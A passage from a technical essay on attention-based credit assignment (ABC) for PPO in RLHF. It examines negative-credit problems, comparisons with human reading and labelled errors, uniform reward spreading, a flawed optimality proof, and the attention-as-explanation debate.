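Credit at the end marker is sometimes deserved, because stopping is one of the policy's decisions. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models whose output at every token predicts the final score. The prediction often jumps at the end marker, because until then the answer could still add a mistake. In one example, the prompt asks for the first 10 Fibonacci numbers, and the predicted score falls when the answer continues to an eleventh.

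### Praise and blame in the same answer

The film review in *SCAR* where ABC credits the final full stop also illustrates the sign problem. The prompt is "While some scenes were", and the policy calls the scenes "disturbing to sit through", then praises "a deeply powerful and moving story". The reward model, a sentiment classifier, rates the review as positive overall. ABC's rewards for "disturbing to sit through" round to 0.0. *SCAR*'s own rule, which scores versions of the text with parts blanked out, gives 4.0 to "moving", 2.2 to "powerful", 0.8 to the full stop, and negative rewards to several words near the start.

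These alternative numbers are not ground truth either, because the classifier wasn't trained on reviews with blanks in them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the full stop is an attention sink that carries no information about the review or a token that holds a summary of it. But even without precise ground truth, "moving" should earn more credit than a full stop in a test of positive sentiment.

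Non-negative weights cannot give a token a reward opposite in sign to the total score. Suppose the praise in a review adds 3 to the score and the complaint subtracts 1, for a total of 2. ABC's rewards are shares of 2, so the complaint gets between 0 and 2. Zero is closest to the correct value of -1, but it requires the reward model to pay the complaint no attention. The model has to attend to the complaint somewhere to lower the score because of it. Even if the weights exactly matched the sizes of the two contributions, at 0.75 and 0.25, the complaint would get a reward of 0.5 despite lowering the score by 1.

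Weights that measure importance more accurately can make this error worse. The complaint would get no reward if its weight were 0, but it gets a positive reward if its weight reflects how much it mattered. Similarly, when the score is negative, ABC punishes an accurate sentence in a bad answer more heavily if the reward model gave it more attention.

PPO still gets some information about the complaint from the total, because reviews without it score 3 instead of 2. The critic has to learn this by comparing many answers, as it would with a terminal reward. A review can contain a real fault and still score well above 0, so the defence that mixed answers score near 0 does not help here.

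### Comparisons with readers and with labelled mistakes

One way to check whether attention weights are sensible is to compare them with how people read. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people who read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. The 360 English prompts, with two answers each, came from a public collection of rated conversations. The researchers split the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three readers, who each judged 30 prompts and could skip those they knew too little about. For every word, they computed the total reading time, the length of the first look and the number of looks.

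They then ran the same answers through a range of language models, including three reward models, and ranked the words in each answer by how much attention each word received. They measured how well a model's attention matches human reading by computing the rank correlation between its word ranking and the readers' measures, averaged over the answers.

Training a model to predict preferences did not improve the match. The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 generally had higher correlations than the reward model built on it. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, matched the readers better than any of the text generators did. The reward models matched better when given the prompt as well as the answer. For the text generators, including the reward models, the best match usually came from the middle and upper layers, so these results give no reason to prefer the last layer.

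Part of the match may come from word length. Readers spent more time on longer words (a correlation of 0.43) and looked at them more often (0.46). The researchers added up the attention on all the tokens in a word, and longer words tend to have more tokens, so some correlation would appear even if the model spread its attention evenly over the tokens.

The attention in this study also differs from ABC's in almost every respect:

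| | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | ABC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention paid by | every position in the answer | the last position only |
| Layer | the one that best matches the readers | the last |
| Numbers used | the comparisons before the softmax | the weights after the softmax |
| Punctuation | usually merged with the neighbouring word | separate tokens with their own credit |

Merging punctuation with words would hide the sinks that matter most for ABC, because attention on a final full stop would count as attention on the last word of the sentence.

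Even a perfect match with readers' attention would not establish that the weights show what earned the score. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depended on, and one that looks sensible to people may not be faithful. A reward model could attend to the same words as a careful reader and still base its score on the length of the answer. Researchers have mostly studied faithfulness in text classifiers. For reward models, the obvious test would be to remove or replace each token, measure the change in the score, and compare the changes with ABC's shares. None of the work on sinks, eye movements or sublayers includes this test.

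The closest thing to a direct test is Nikulkov's experiment on ProcessBench, a benchmark of step-by-step math solutions with labels for the first wrong step. Nikulkov computed ABC's token rewards for each solution and summed them from left to right, then classified each step as right or wrong from the change in the running total over that step, using a threshold tuned on the easiest of the four problem sets. The F1 score below combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, with a maximum of 100.

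| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| ABC | 24.7 |
| Nikulkov's model, from its outputs at each step | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, another method that needs no step labels | 43.2 |
| Best model trained on step labels | 78.3 |

ABC did worst on the hardest set, scoring 15.1, compared with 38.5 on the easiest. The ABC and Nikulkov rows come from the same network, so its attention weights were much less informative about mistakes than its outputs. The sign problem probably contributed. When a solution has a negative score, ABC also gives negative rewards to the correct steps before the mistake, so only the size of the reward can distinguish them from the wrong step.

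This comparison is less fair than it looks, because Nikulkov had trained that network specifically to produce meaningful outputs at every token, and ordinary reward models get no such training. In Nikulkov's tests, ordinary models given only the first half of each answer picked the better answer 48% to 60% of the time, close to chance. When Nikulkov trained a model of the same design on general preference data instead of mathematics, its own outputs scored 23.7 on ProcessBench, slightly below ABC. Two models that other developers had trained on step labels scored 26.6 and 28.4, not far above ABC.

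So ABC's shares may contain some information about where a solution goes wrong, but the table has no row for random guessing or equal shares, so it doesn't show how much. The test is also limited because it used a single network with an unusual training objective, and because finding the first error in a proof is a narrower task than dividing credit for a helpful answer.

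## The case that spreading the reward matters more than where it goes

ABC could help training even if attention weights carry little information about which tokens were responsible for the score. It gives some reward at every token, so PPO no longer has to propagate all the credit back from the end of the answer. If most of the benefit comes from this, almost any division of the reward, including equal shares, would work nearly as well. Chan and colleagues partly agree, since one of their two main conclusions is that simple methods, such as smoothing the reward evenly over the answer, can make training more robust.

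Uniform spreading is the simplest such method. It gives each token of a $T$-token answer the score divided by $T$, so the return still equals the score.

### How quickly credit fades

With γ = 1, we can write GAE as a sum of surprises, as in NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

If the critic is untrained and outputs 0 in every state, the surprise δ at each token equals the reward there, and a reward that arrives $l$ tokens later counts for $\lambda^l$ of its value.

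Take an answer of 101 tokens with a score of 1, and λ = 0.95. The terminal reward arrives 100 tokens after the first token, which therefore gets $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.0059. Under uniform spreading the first token gets its own 1/101, plus 0.95 of the next token's 1/101, and so on:

$$\frac{1}{101}\sum_{l=0}^{100} 0.95^l = \frac{1}{101}\cdot\frac{1-0.95^{101}}{1-0.95} \approx 0.197$$

That is about 33 times as much.

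| Token | Advantage, terminal reward | Advantage, uniform spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0059 | 0.197 |
| 26 | 0.021 | 0.194 |
| 51 | 0.077 | 0.184 |
| 76 | 0.277 | 0.146 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.010 |

Under the terminal reward, the last 14 tokens get more than half of the answer's credit, whatever words they are. Under uniform spreading, credit stays nearly level for most of the answer and then drops, so the end marker gets the least.

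The gap widens with answer length T. The first token's credit shrinks exponentially with T under the terminal reward, but only as about 20/T under uniform spreading, which still leaves it 0.04 at 500 tokens.

The terminal reward does worst when the critic starts untrained, and ABC's experiments probably began close to that case. They used the TRL library, which makes the critic by adding an extra output to the policy instead of copying the reward model, so the critic is untrained when a new run starts.

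### What PPO can learn from equal shares

With equal shares, PPO can learn which tokens mattered only by comparing answers.

Suppose half of the policy's 101-token answers open with "No" and score 2, and the other half open with "Yes" and score 0. Spreading the reward uniformly gives "No" an advantage of 0.39 and "Yes" an advantage of 0, so PPO shifts probability towards "No". The terminal reward also favours "No", but its advantages of 0.012 and 0 differ by very little compared with the advantages near the end of the answer, which reach 2. Where the choice of token doesn't affect the score, such as between a comma and a dash, both options get the same advantage on average, so PPO favours neither over many answers.

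Equal shares give every word in a lucky answer some credit, and PPO needs more answers before these errors cancel. More accurate credit would reduce this noise. Someone who thinks spreading the reward matters more can accept this and still hold that noisy credit is a smaller problem than no credit.

### The argument depends on λ

Chan and colleagues list γ = 1 among their PPO settings but do not list λ. They probably used 0.95, the default given in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a later release of TRL. Most of the settings they do list match the defaults there, including the learning rate, the clipping range and the starting weight of the KL penalty. Li and colleagues list 0.95.

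ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.ppo_advantage* module, part of a training library for language models, instead sets λ to 1.0 by default. At λ = 1, the terminal reward doesn't fade as it passes back to earlier tokens. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, every token then gets the full score, whereas uniform spreading gives the full score to the first token and less to later ones. A developer could therefore get credit to the early tokens by raising λ, though this would make the advantages noisier. Neither paper varies λ, so their experiments don't show whether spreading the reward works better than the simpler change of raising λ.

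GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common alternative to PPO, avoids the fading in a similar way. It has no critic, so it samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing their scores. According to *CoRT* (2026), pipelines of this kind give that one advantage to every token in the answer, which is close to using a terminal reward with λ = 1. *CoRT* presents this as a weakness because it leaves no way to allocate credit within an answer. But it also means that a method can train a language model without distinguishing between tokens, provided the signal reaches all of them.

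### Where uniform spreading comes from

The uniform baseline in ABC's experiments is a version of a method that Gangwani, Zhou and Peng introduced in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020). They replaced the environment's reward for each action with the average return of the past episodes that contained that action in that state. They interpret this as splitting each episode's return equally among its steps and averaging each step's credit over episodes. They call equal division "non-committal" and consider it the natural choice when nothing is known about the task's structure.

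Averaging across episodes makes the credit informative. An action that appears mostly in good episodes ends up with a high reward, even though no single episode shows that the action mattered. In a grid world where the agent visits the same squares repeatedly, sensible rewards emerged along the path from start to goal.

Gangwani and colleagues' harder test used simulated walking robots and withheld the whole reward until the last step. A standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, learned nothing useful under this setup. With the uniform credit, it learned faster than every alternative on every task. Some alternatives trained an extra network to produce per-step rewards, including one that used a transformer to predict the return. Gangwani and colleagues suggest that these extra networks were unstable to train.

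So dividing the reward with no information about the task worked better than using divisions a network had learned. This result carries over to language models only in part. Soft actor-critic updates its critic from one step ahead, which is like λ = 0, so a delayed reward hurts it much more than it hurts PPO with λ = 0.95. A walking robot also passes through similar positions in many episodes, and the critic can average over them. Text has little such overlap, so Chan and colleagues divide each answer's score by the answer's length.

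### Longer answers

The most direct evidence on language models comes from an experiment by Chan and colleagues that varied answer length. They trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and forced the length into one of four ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. They compared ordinary PPO with ABC, uniform spreading, and two variants that take attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. All five methods used the same total reward and PPO settings.

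The table applies the earlier calculation to the middle of each range, again with a blank critic and λ = 0.95.

| Answer length | First token, terminal reward | First token, uniform spreading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.292 | 0.578 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.081 | 0.369 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.0062 | 0.199 | 32 |
| 150 | 0.0005 | 0.133 | 280 |

As the reviews got longer, ordinary PPO became less stable. Runs often found a good policy and then diverged from it. These failed runs lowered the average, while the successful runs did about as well as those with shorter reviews. All the dense methods stayed stable and reached higher rewards on long reviews than on short ones.

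Training was stable with all four ways of dividing the score, which fits the view that spreading is what matters. This held even though equal shares contain no information about the text and Chan and colleagues expected the policy's attention to be less useful than the reward model's. But stable training doesn't guarantee a high final reward. In their main film-review runs, uniform spreading ended with a lower reward than even putting the whole score on the last token.

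Fading credit only loosely explains the instability. It would slow learning on early tokens at the start of training, when the critic is untrained, but the failures came after the policy had become good, when the critic had been training for a while. Something else may be involved, such as large, noisy advantages at the end of long answers.

Chan and colleagues also caution that they did not search extensively for better hyperparameters, and that ordinary PPO might fail less often with other settings. Besides λ, batch size is an obvious setting to change. They used batches of 16 answers, compared with Hugging Face's default of 128, and small batches make the updates noisier. They respond that the dense methods worked with the same settings. That is a practical advantage, but they demonstrated it only with a small model, a sentiment classifier as the reward model, and reviews of at most 160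 tokens.

### The critic's loss

In the dialogue experiment, Chan and colleagues also found that the critic's training loss was much lower with ABC than with the terminal reward. They explain that dense rewards reduce the variance of the λ-returns, the estimates of reward-to-go that the critic learns to predict, so the critic converges faster and the advantages improve.

This would be a benefit of spreading, since the explanation doesn't require the reward to go to the right tokens. However, part of the drop in the critic's error is automatic. Suppose the critic has learned the average score and the length of the answer, but nothing about whether this particular answer is good. If the answer scores 2 above average, the critic's prediction under the terminal reward is 2 too low at every token. Under uniform spreading, the policy has already collected half the score by the middle of the answer,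 so the prediction there is only 1 too low, and near the end the error is close to 0.

Averaged over the answer, the squared error falls to about a third, or to a little over a quarter with λ-returns at 0.95 and 101 tokens. The critic is no better at judging answers in either case. The useful signal shrinks too, because a token halfway through the answer can now earn credit for only half of its effect on the score.

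A lower loss is therefore weak evidence of a better critic. Chan and colleagues discuss only ABC and the terminal reward when explaining this result, so they also don't separate the effect of spreading the reward from the effect of attention.

### Adding noise to the credit

Li and colleagues tested more directly how accurate the credit has to be. Their method, RED, runs the reward model's output layer at every token of the answer and pays each token the change in the output since the previous token. They then corrupted these rewards with random noise. For every token except the last, the noisy reward was

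$$\tilde r_t + \alpha\, n_t, \qquad n_t \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\tilde r_t$ is RED's reward, σ is the standard deviation of the token rewards in that answer, and α sets the intensity. They subtracted the sum of all the added noise from the last token's reward, so the return did not change.

The experiment used PPO on Nectar, a question-answering dataset. (The base model is LLaMA in the text but LLaMA3 in the figure's caption.) RED still beat the terminal reward at a noise intensity of 1.0, where the noise varies as much as the rewards. Li and colleagues take this as support for the claim that a redistribution can help without being optimal.

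Noise at an intensity of 1.0 leaves a lot of the original signal. When the noise has the same variance as the rewards, the correlation between the noisy rewards and the original ones is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, leaving aside the last token. The test therefore shows that PPO tolerates moderately inaccurate credit, but not that it does well with credit unrelated to the tokens, as in uniform spreading. Shuffling RED's rewards among the tokens of each answer would come closer to testing that, because it would keep the amounts and the total but randomize their placement.

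A difference in returns also complicates the comparison with the terminal reward. RED's token rewards add up to the score minus the reward model's output for the prompt alone, so its return differs from the baseline's. The noise test kept RED's return fixed and so did not remove this difference. In a separate run, Li and colleagues made the returns equal by spreading the missing amount evenly over the tokens. On Nectar with LLaMA, the average test score was 1.46 for ordinary PPO, 3.48 for RED and 2.77 for RED with equal returns. About a third of RED's gain disappeared once the returns matched. The remaining two thirds could come from spreading the reward, from RED's information about individual tokens, or from both.

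One result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the idea that any way of spreading the reward works. ABC spreads the reward too, yet on Nectar it scored below ordinary PPO with both base models Li and colleagues tried it on. This may be because the attention weights sat mostly on a few tokens near the end, in which case ABC would hardly have spread the reward at all. Li and colleagues instead suspect that the weights gave PPO inaccurate guidance, which would mean that where the reward goes does matter.

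## Whether the optimal policy stays the same

Adding rewards to a task can change which policy is best. If every comma earned a reward of 0.1, a policy could collect more reward by filling its answers with commas than by answering well. Chan and colleagues try to prove that ABC leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Their conclusion is correct, but their proof does not establish it. Even a correct proof would not guarantee that PPO moves towards the optimal policy.

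### The theorem behind the proof

The proof relies on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, which is also the basis for SECRET's extra reward. It covers any added reward of the form $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where Φ gives each state a number called its potential. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) compares the potential to a landscape. With γ = 1, an agent earns a reward by moving uphill and loses the same amount by moving back down, so it gains no extra reward by walking in a circle.

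Over an answer of $T$ tokens, the added rewards nearly all cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

Here $s_1$ is the prompt and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished answer. The policy doesn't affect $\Phi(s_1)$, but it does choose the finished answer. If answers with many commas had a high potential, the comma problem would return. The potential therefore has to be zero at the end of every answer. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this fix to a 2017 paper by Grzes. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added.

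If the potential meets this condition, the correct advantages don't change either, as Li and colleagues prove in an appendix. From state $s$, the expected reward-to-go of every action falls by $\Phi(s)$, and so does the prediction of an accurate critic, so the advantage, which is the difference between them, stays the same. This requires that $\Phi(s)$ not depend on the next action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that when the potential does depend on the action, the agent has to add it back before comparing actions, or it may pick the wrong one.

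### Proposition 3.1

The first ABC formula adds the attention rewards to the terminal reward. Chan and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that, when γ = 1, a language model that is optimal for this new reward is also optimal for the terminal reward alone.

The proof looks for a potential that rises by exactly the attention reward at each token. Chan and colleagues choose

$$\Phi(s) = \text{score} \times \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{tokens written so far}} \bar\alpha_i$$

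When the policy writes token $t$, the sum grows by $\bar\alpha_t$, so the potential grows by $\bar\alpha_t$ times the score. This increase is the attention reward, so the optimal policy stays the same by the 1999 theorem.

In the five-token answer "Whales are mammals.", with a score of 2.0, the potential starts at 0 and rises to 0.1, 0.3, 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0. It is 0.3 after "Whales are", but that value is computed from the score and attention weights of the finished answer, which doesn't exist yet. If the policy writes "fish" next and the answer scores 0, the potential after "Whales are" is 0. The same state can therefore have two different potentials, while the theorem requires each state to have only one.

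Chan and colleagues partly anticipate this. They define the score of an unfinished answer as the score of the finished answer the policy would produce from it. If the policy always picks its most likely next token, each unfinished answer has only one continuation, so the potential is a function of the state. For a policy that samples, they suggest taking the expectation over continuations.

Neither version repairs the proof. Suppose the policy would continue "Whales are" with "mammals", so the potential there is 0.3. If it writes "fish" instead, the potential drops to 0, and the shaping formula gives "fish" a reward of −0.3, while ABC gives it 0. The two rewards agree when the policy writes the token it would have written anyway, but proving that the optimal policy stays the same requires comparing that token with the alternatives. If the potential is an expectation, it averages over many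 possible answers, while ABC bases its rewards on the one answer the policy wrote.

Both versions also make the potential depend on the current policy, so it changes during training. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed over time.

The potential also does not end at zero. The shares of a finished answer add up to one, so its final potential equals the score. This is harmless, because the leftover term is the score itself and adding it doubles every return. The mixed formula has no leftover term. It equals the terminal reward, plus β times the attention reward at every token, minus β times the score at the last token, and these adjustments add up to zero in every answer. The dependence on tokens that the policy has not written yet is the more serious defect.

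### What the return guarantees

The conclusion also follows from a simpler argument that doesn't use a potential function. With γ = 1, an answer's return is its score under the mixed formula and twice its score under the first formula, so a policy's expected return is its expected score or twice that. ABC and the terminal reward therefore rank policies the same way and have the same optimal policy.

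This argument also covers β = 1, where the return still equals the score and so the optimal policy is the same. Chan and colleagues believe that their proposition fails there, because their proof treats the attention reward as an addition to the terminal reward, and at β = 1 there is no terminal reward.

Li and colleagues use the same idea for RED. They take it from RUDDER, a 2019 method for redistributing delayed rewards. *RUDDER* showed that two tasks have the same optimal policies if they have the same expected return and differ only in how they distribute the reward, even if the rewards depend on the whole history instead of only on the current state. *SCAR* presents its proof as an application of potential-based shaping, but its derivation shows only that the total reward for each answer does not change, which is enough to conclude that the optimal policy stays the same.

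The argument needs γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the 100th token would count for 37% as much as the same reward at the first token. An answer with more attention on its early tokens would then have a higher return than an equally good answer with more attention on its late tokens. Chan and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their experiments.

### The KL penalty

Proposition 3.1 covers only the score, but PPO maximises the score minus the KL penalty. The first ABC formula doubles the score, which has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty weight κ.

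The size of the change follows from a known result, which Li and colleagues quote. The policy that best balances score against penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer}) \times \exp(\text{score}/\kappa)$$

Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two answers that score 1 and 0.8, and κ is 0.2, the starting value in Chan and colleagues' experiments. The optimal policy picks the better answer 73% of the time, or 88% if both scores double. So when the objective includes the penalty, doubling the scores changes the optimal policy, but only by moving it further from the reference model in the direction the scores already favoured.

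The mixed formula avoids this because it keeps the return equal to the score. Chan and colleagues also hold the total reward constant across the methods they compare, and they let κ adapt during training towards a target divergence, so a weaker penalty is unlikely to explain much of their results.

### What PPO computes

PPO may not find the best policy, even though ABC leaves that policy unchanged. PPO evaluates each token by its reward-to-go, which is safe only if a token can't change the rewards before it. Under ABC, a later token can raise or lower the rewards of earlier tokens, because the score and all the shares depend on the finished answer.

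Let $A_t$ be the total share of the tokens before token $t$. Under the mixed formula, the reward-to-go at token $t$ is

$$\text{score} \times (1 - \beta A_t)$$

Under the terminal reward, the return is just the score. If scores are positive, ABC favours tokens that draw attention away from the earlier part of the answer, even when they lower the score somewhat.

Consider an answer of two tokens, with invented numbers. The first token is always the same. The second can be C, which leads to a score of 1 and has an attention share of 0.1, or D, which leads to a score of 0.8 and has a share of 0.9. D could be a punctuation mark that acts as an attention sink. With β = 1, the rewards are:

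| | Answer with C | Answer with D |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reward at the first token | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Reward at the second token | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Return | 1 | 0.8 |

C is the better choice and has the higher return. But when PPO evaluates the second token, it compares 0.1 for C with 0.72 for D and favours D. Choosing C also raises the first token's reward from 0.08 to 0.9, but PPO leaves that 0.82 increase out of the comparison.

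If the probability of C rises by one percentage point, the expected score rises by 0.002. PPO estimates that it falls by 0.0062, so the training signal has the wrong sign and is about three times too large. A better critic would not help. If the policy picks C and D equally often, an accurate critic predicts a reward-to-go of 0.41, which gives advantages of −0.31 for C and +0.31 for D, while the correct values are +0.1 and −0.1. Changing λ makes no difference either, because the second token is the last. PPO would train the policy to write D nearly every time and end with a score close to 0.8.

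A smaller β reduces the error. The second token's reward is $1 - 0.9\beta$ for C and $0.8 - 0.08\beta$ for D, so PPO favours C only if β is below 0.2/0.82, or about 0.24. The first ABC formula has the same effect as β = 0.5 with every reward doubled. It gives C a reward of 1.1 and D a reward of 1.52, so PPO favours the worse token even though Proposition 3.1 covers this formula.

Adding the earlier rewards back before evaluating each token would remove the bias. At β = 1, every token's total would then be the whole score. When λ = 1, PPO computes the same total from the terminal reward, so the correction would undo ABC.

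Rewards can be given early without this bias if they depend only on the tokens written so far, as RED's do. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) adapts RUDDER to the long reasoning that language models write before an answer, and gives the condition for an optimal redistribution. Each step should receive the change in the expected final reward, so that the expected reward from later steps is always zero. In the two-token example, if the policy picks C and D equally often, the expected score before the second token is 0.9, so C should receive 0.1 and D should receive −0.1. The first token's reward of 0.9 is the same in both cases, so PPO can safely ignore it.

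Nobody seems to have measured how large the bias is in real ABC training. In a long answer, one token will rarely move as much attention as D does, but it will rarely change the score by much either, so the relative size of the two effects is what matters.

### The zero point of the scores

The direction of the bias depends on the zero point of the reward model's scores. Under the terminal reward, adding a constant $c$ to every score adds $c$ to every reward-to-go, and the critic can learn to subtract it. Under ABC, the same change adds $c(1 - \beta A_t)$, which the critic can't subtract because $A_t$ depends on the token that PPO is evaluating.

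The table repeats the example at β = 1 with different constants. People's preferences between C and D are identical in every row.

| Added to every score | Scores of C and D | Second-token reward, C | Second-token reward, D | PPO favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.62 | D |
| 0 | 1 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 | D |
| −0.9 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 | C |
| −1 | 0 and −0.2 | 0 | −0.18 | C |
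| −3 | −2 and −2.2 | −0.2 | −1.98 | C |

Subtracting 1 from every score is enough to reverse the preference. The average scores of Huang and colleagues' reward models varied by more than 1 between random seeds, so the seed alone could determine which token PPO favours.

Lower scores are not safer in general. PPO favours C in the last row because negative scores reverse the incentive, so it now favours tokens that leave attention on the earlier part of the answer. If C's share were 0.9 and D's were 0.1, their rewards would be −1.8 and −0.22, and PPO would favour D.

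If one score is positive and the other negative, PPO always ranks the two tokens correctly, because the factor $1 - \beta A_t$ is never negative and so can shrink a score but can't change its sign. This is a reason to subtract each prompt's average score before dividing the score among the tokens, which would protect comparisons between above-average and below-average answers. Two above-average answers could still end up in the wrong order, but the error would be smaller because their scores would be closer to zero.

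### Uniform spreading and length

Uniform spreading has a milder version of the problem. Each token's share is $1/T$, so the tokens before token $t$ have a total share of $(t-1)/T$, which later tokens can affect only by changing the length of the answer. PPO therefore ranks tokens correctly between answers of the same length.

The optimal policy may change when answers differ in length. Suppose a policy has written 99 tokens and can either write the end marker or write another 10 tokens before stopping. Both answers score 1, and attention is spread evenly over the tokens. The reward-to-go is 1/100, or 0.01, if the policy stops now and 11/110, or 0.1, if it continues. PPO would favour the longer answer even though it is no better. With negative scores, it would favour stopping. Length limits, like those Chan and colleagues imposed on their film reviews, restrict this effect.

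ABC has the same tendency, because it usually spreads the remaining reward over more tokens when an answer continues. A large share of the reward on the end marker would offset this tendency.

### How later work treats the proposition

Published criticism of the proof is hard to find. *SCAR* objects to ABC's use of attention but accepts that ABC preserves the optimal policy through potential-based shaping. Li and colleagues cite both Chan and colleagues and the 1999 theorem to support their own method.

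A similar claim about reward shaping has failed before. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to convert any reward that depends on the current state and action into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the added rewards during training, so that the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy holds by the end. A developer could do the same with ABC by lowering β to 0 during training.

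Chan and colleagues would probably reply that a small β handles the problem, since it leaves most of the score at the last token. This is a reasonable defence. If both scores are positive, PPO can favour the worse of two final tokens only if its score is more than $1 - \beta$ times the better one, so with β = 0.1 the policy gives up at most 10% of the better score. However, the size of that 10% depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary. If scores are around 10, the policy could give up one point, and under the Bradley-Terry formula people would prefer the better of two answers one point apart about 73% of the time.

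A small β also gives up most of the benefit of early rewards. Chan and colleagues found that the average reward on film reviews rose steadily as they increased β from 0 to 1, where the bias is largest. ABC's average reward during training was 8.32, so most reviews must have scored well above zero, and the zero point gave no protection against the bias. This is evidence that the benefits of ABC can outweigh the bias, but they report no such comparison for summarisation or dialogue.

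## What the debate over attention as explanation found

Chan and colleagues treat the reward model's attention weights as a measure of how much each token contributed to the score. Researchers studying text classifiers had long made the same assumption, and many papers highlighted the most attended words in a document to explain a classifier's decision. In 2019, three papers tested the assumption and reached different conclusions.

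The dispute is about two meanings of "explanation". Suppose a classifier labels the review "What a waste of time" as negative, with most of its attention on "waste". A reader would find it plausible that "waste" caused the decision, but the explanation is faithful only if the output depended on that word.

Plausibility has some value when a person must decide whether to trust a classifier. ABC passes the attention weights directly to PPO without anyone reading them, so only their faithfulness matters.

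### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word and keeps a running memory. Their networks processed each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting newsgroup posts, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

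"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures put all the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

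| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

(The ranges cover the two classes in each classification task.)

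A τ of 0.37 means that the two measures agree on which of two words matters more about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the hockey posts, τ is 0.08, which means they agree about 54% of the time.

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word on its own before the attention layer, and agreement is much higher there. Jain and Wallace suggest that in the recurrent network, the vector at each word also contains information from the other words, so a large weight on the vector at "waste" need not mean that the word "waste" mattered.

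"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that long texts contain many unimportant words, whose ranking is close to random and could lower τ. But the gradient and leave-one-out measures usually agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, and noise from unimportant words should have lowered that agreement too. The paper also leaves open that attention may agree with the other measures on the few most important words. This matters for ABC because, if the weights are concentrated on a few tokens, those tokens get most of the reward.

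### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights in trained networks while keeping everything else fixed. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. For each text, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the network's predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01, and shuffling changed it by a median of only 0.006.

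"Attention is not Explanation" then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the alternative weights highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives existed for many texts in most tasks. The main exception was notes about patients with diabetes, where a few specific words are probably enough to determine the diagnosis.

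Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to this experiment. The altered weights came from a separate search for each text, and no trained network had produced them. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so, unsurprisingly, many weightings lead to the same result.

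"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention can be used as explanation. One retrains the network with equal weights on every word, to check whether it needs attention at all. Performance was measured by F1, which balances missed positives against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The paper left out the hockey and baseball task, and a news task with a similarly small drop, from the remaining tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

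Another test trains the same network with eight random seeds to measure how much attention varies by chance. For notes about patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between seeds, so the altered weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less remarkable. On a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the weights barely changed with the seed.

For a third test, they trained a complete network, the adversary, to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. This partly worked. On IMDb, the adversary's F1 was 0.906, about the same as the original's, with quite different attention. But the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching one text at a time.

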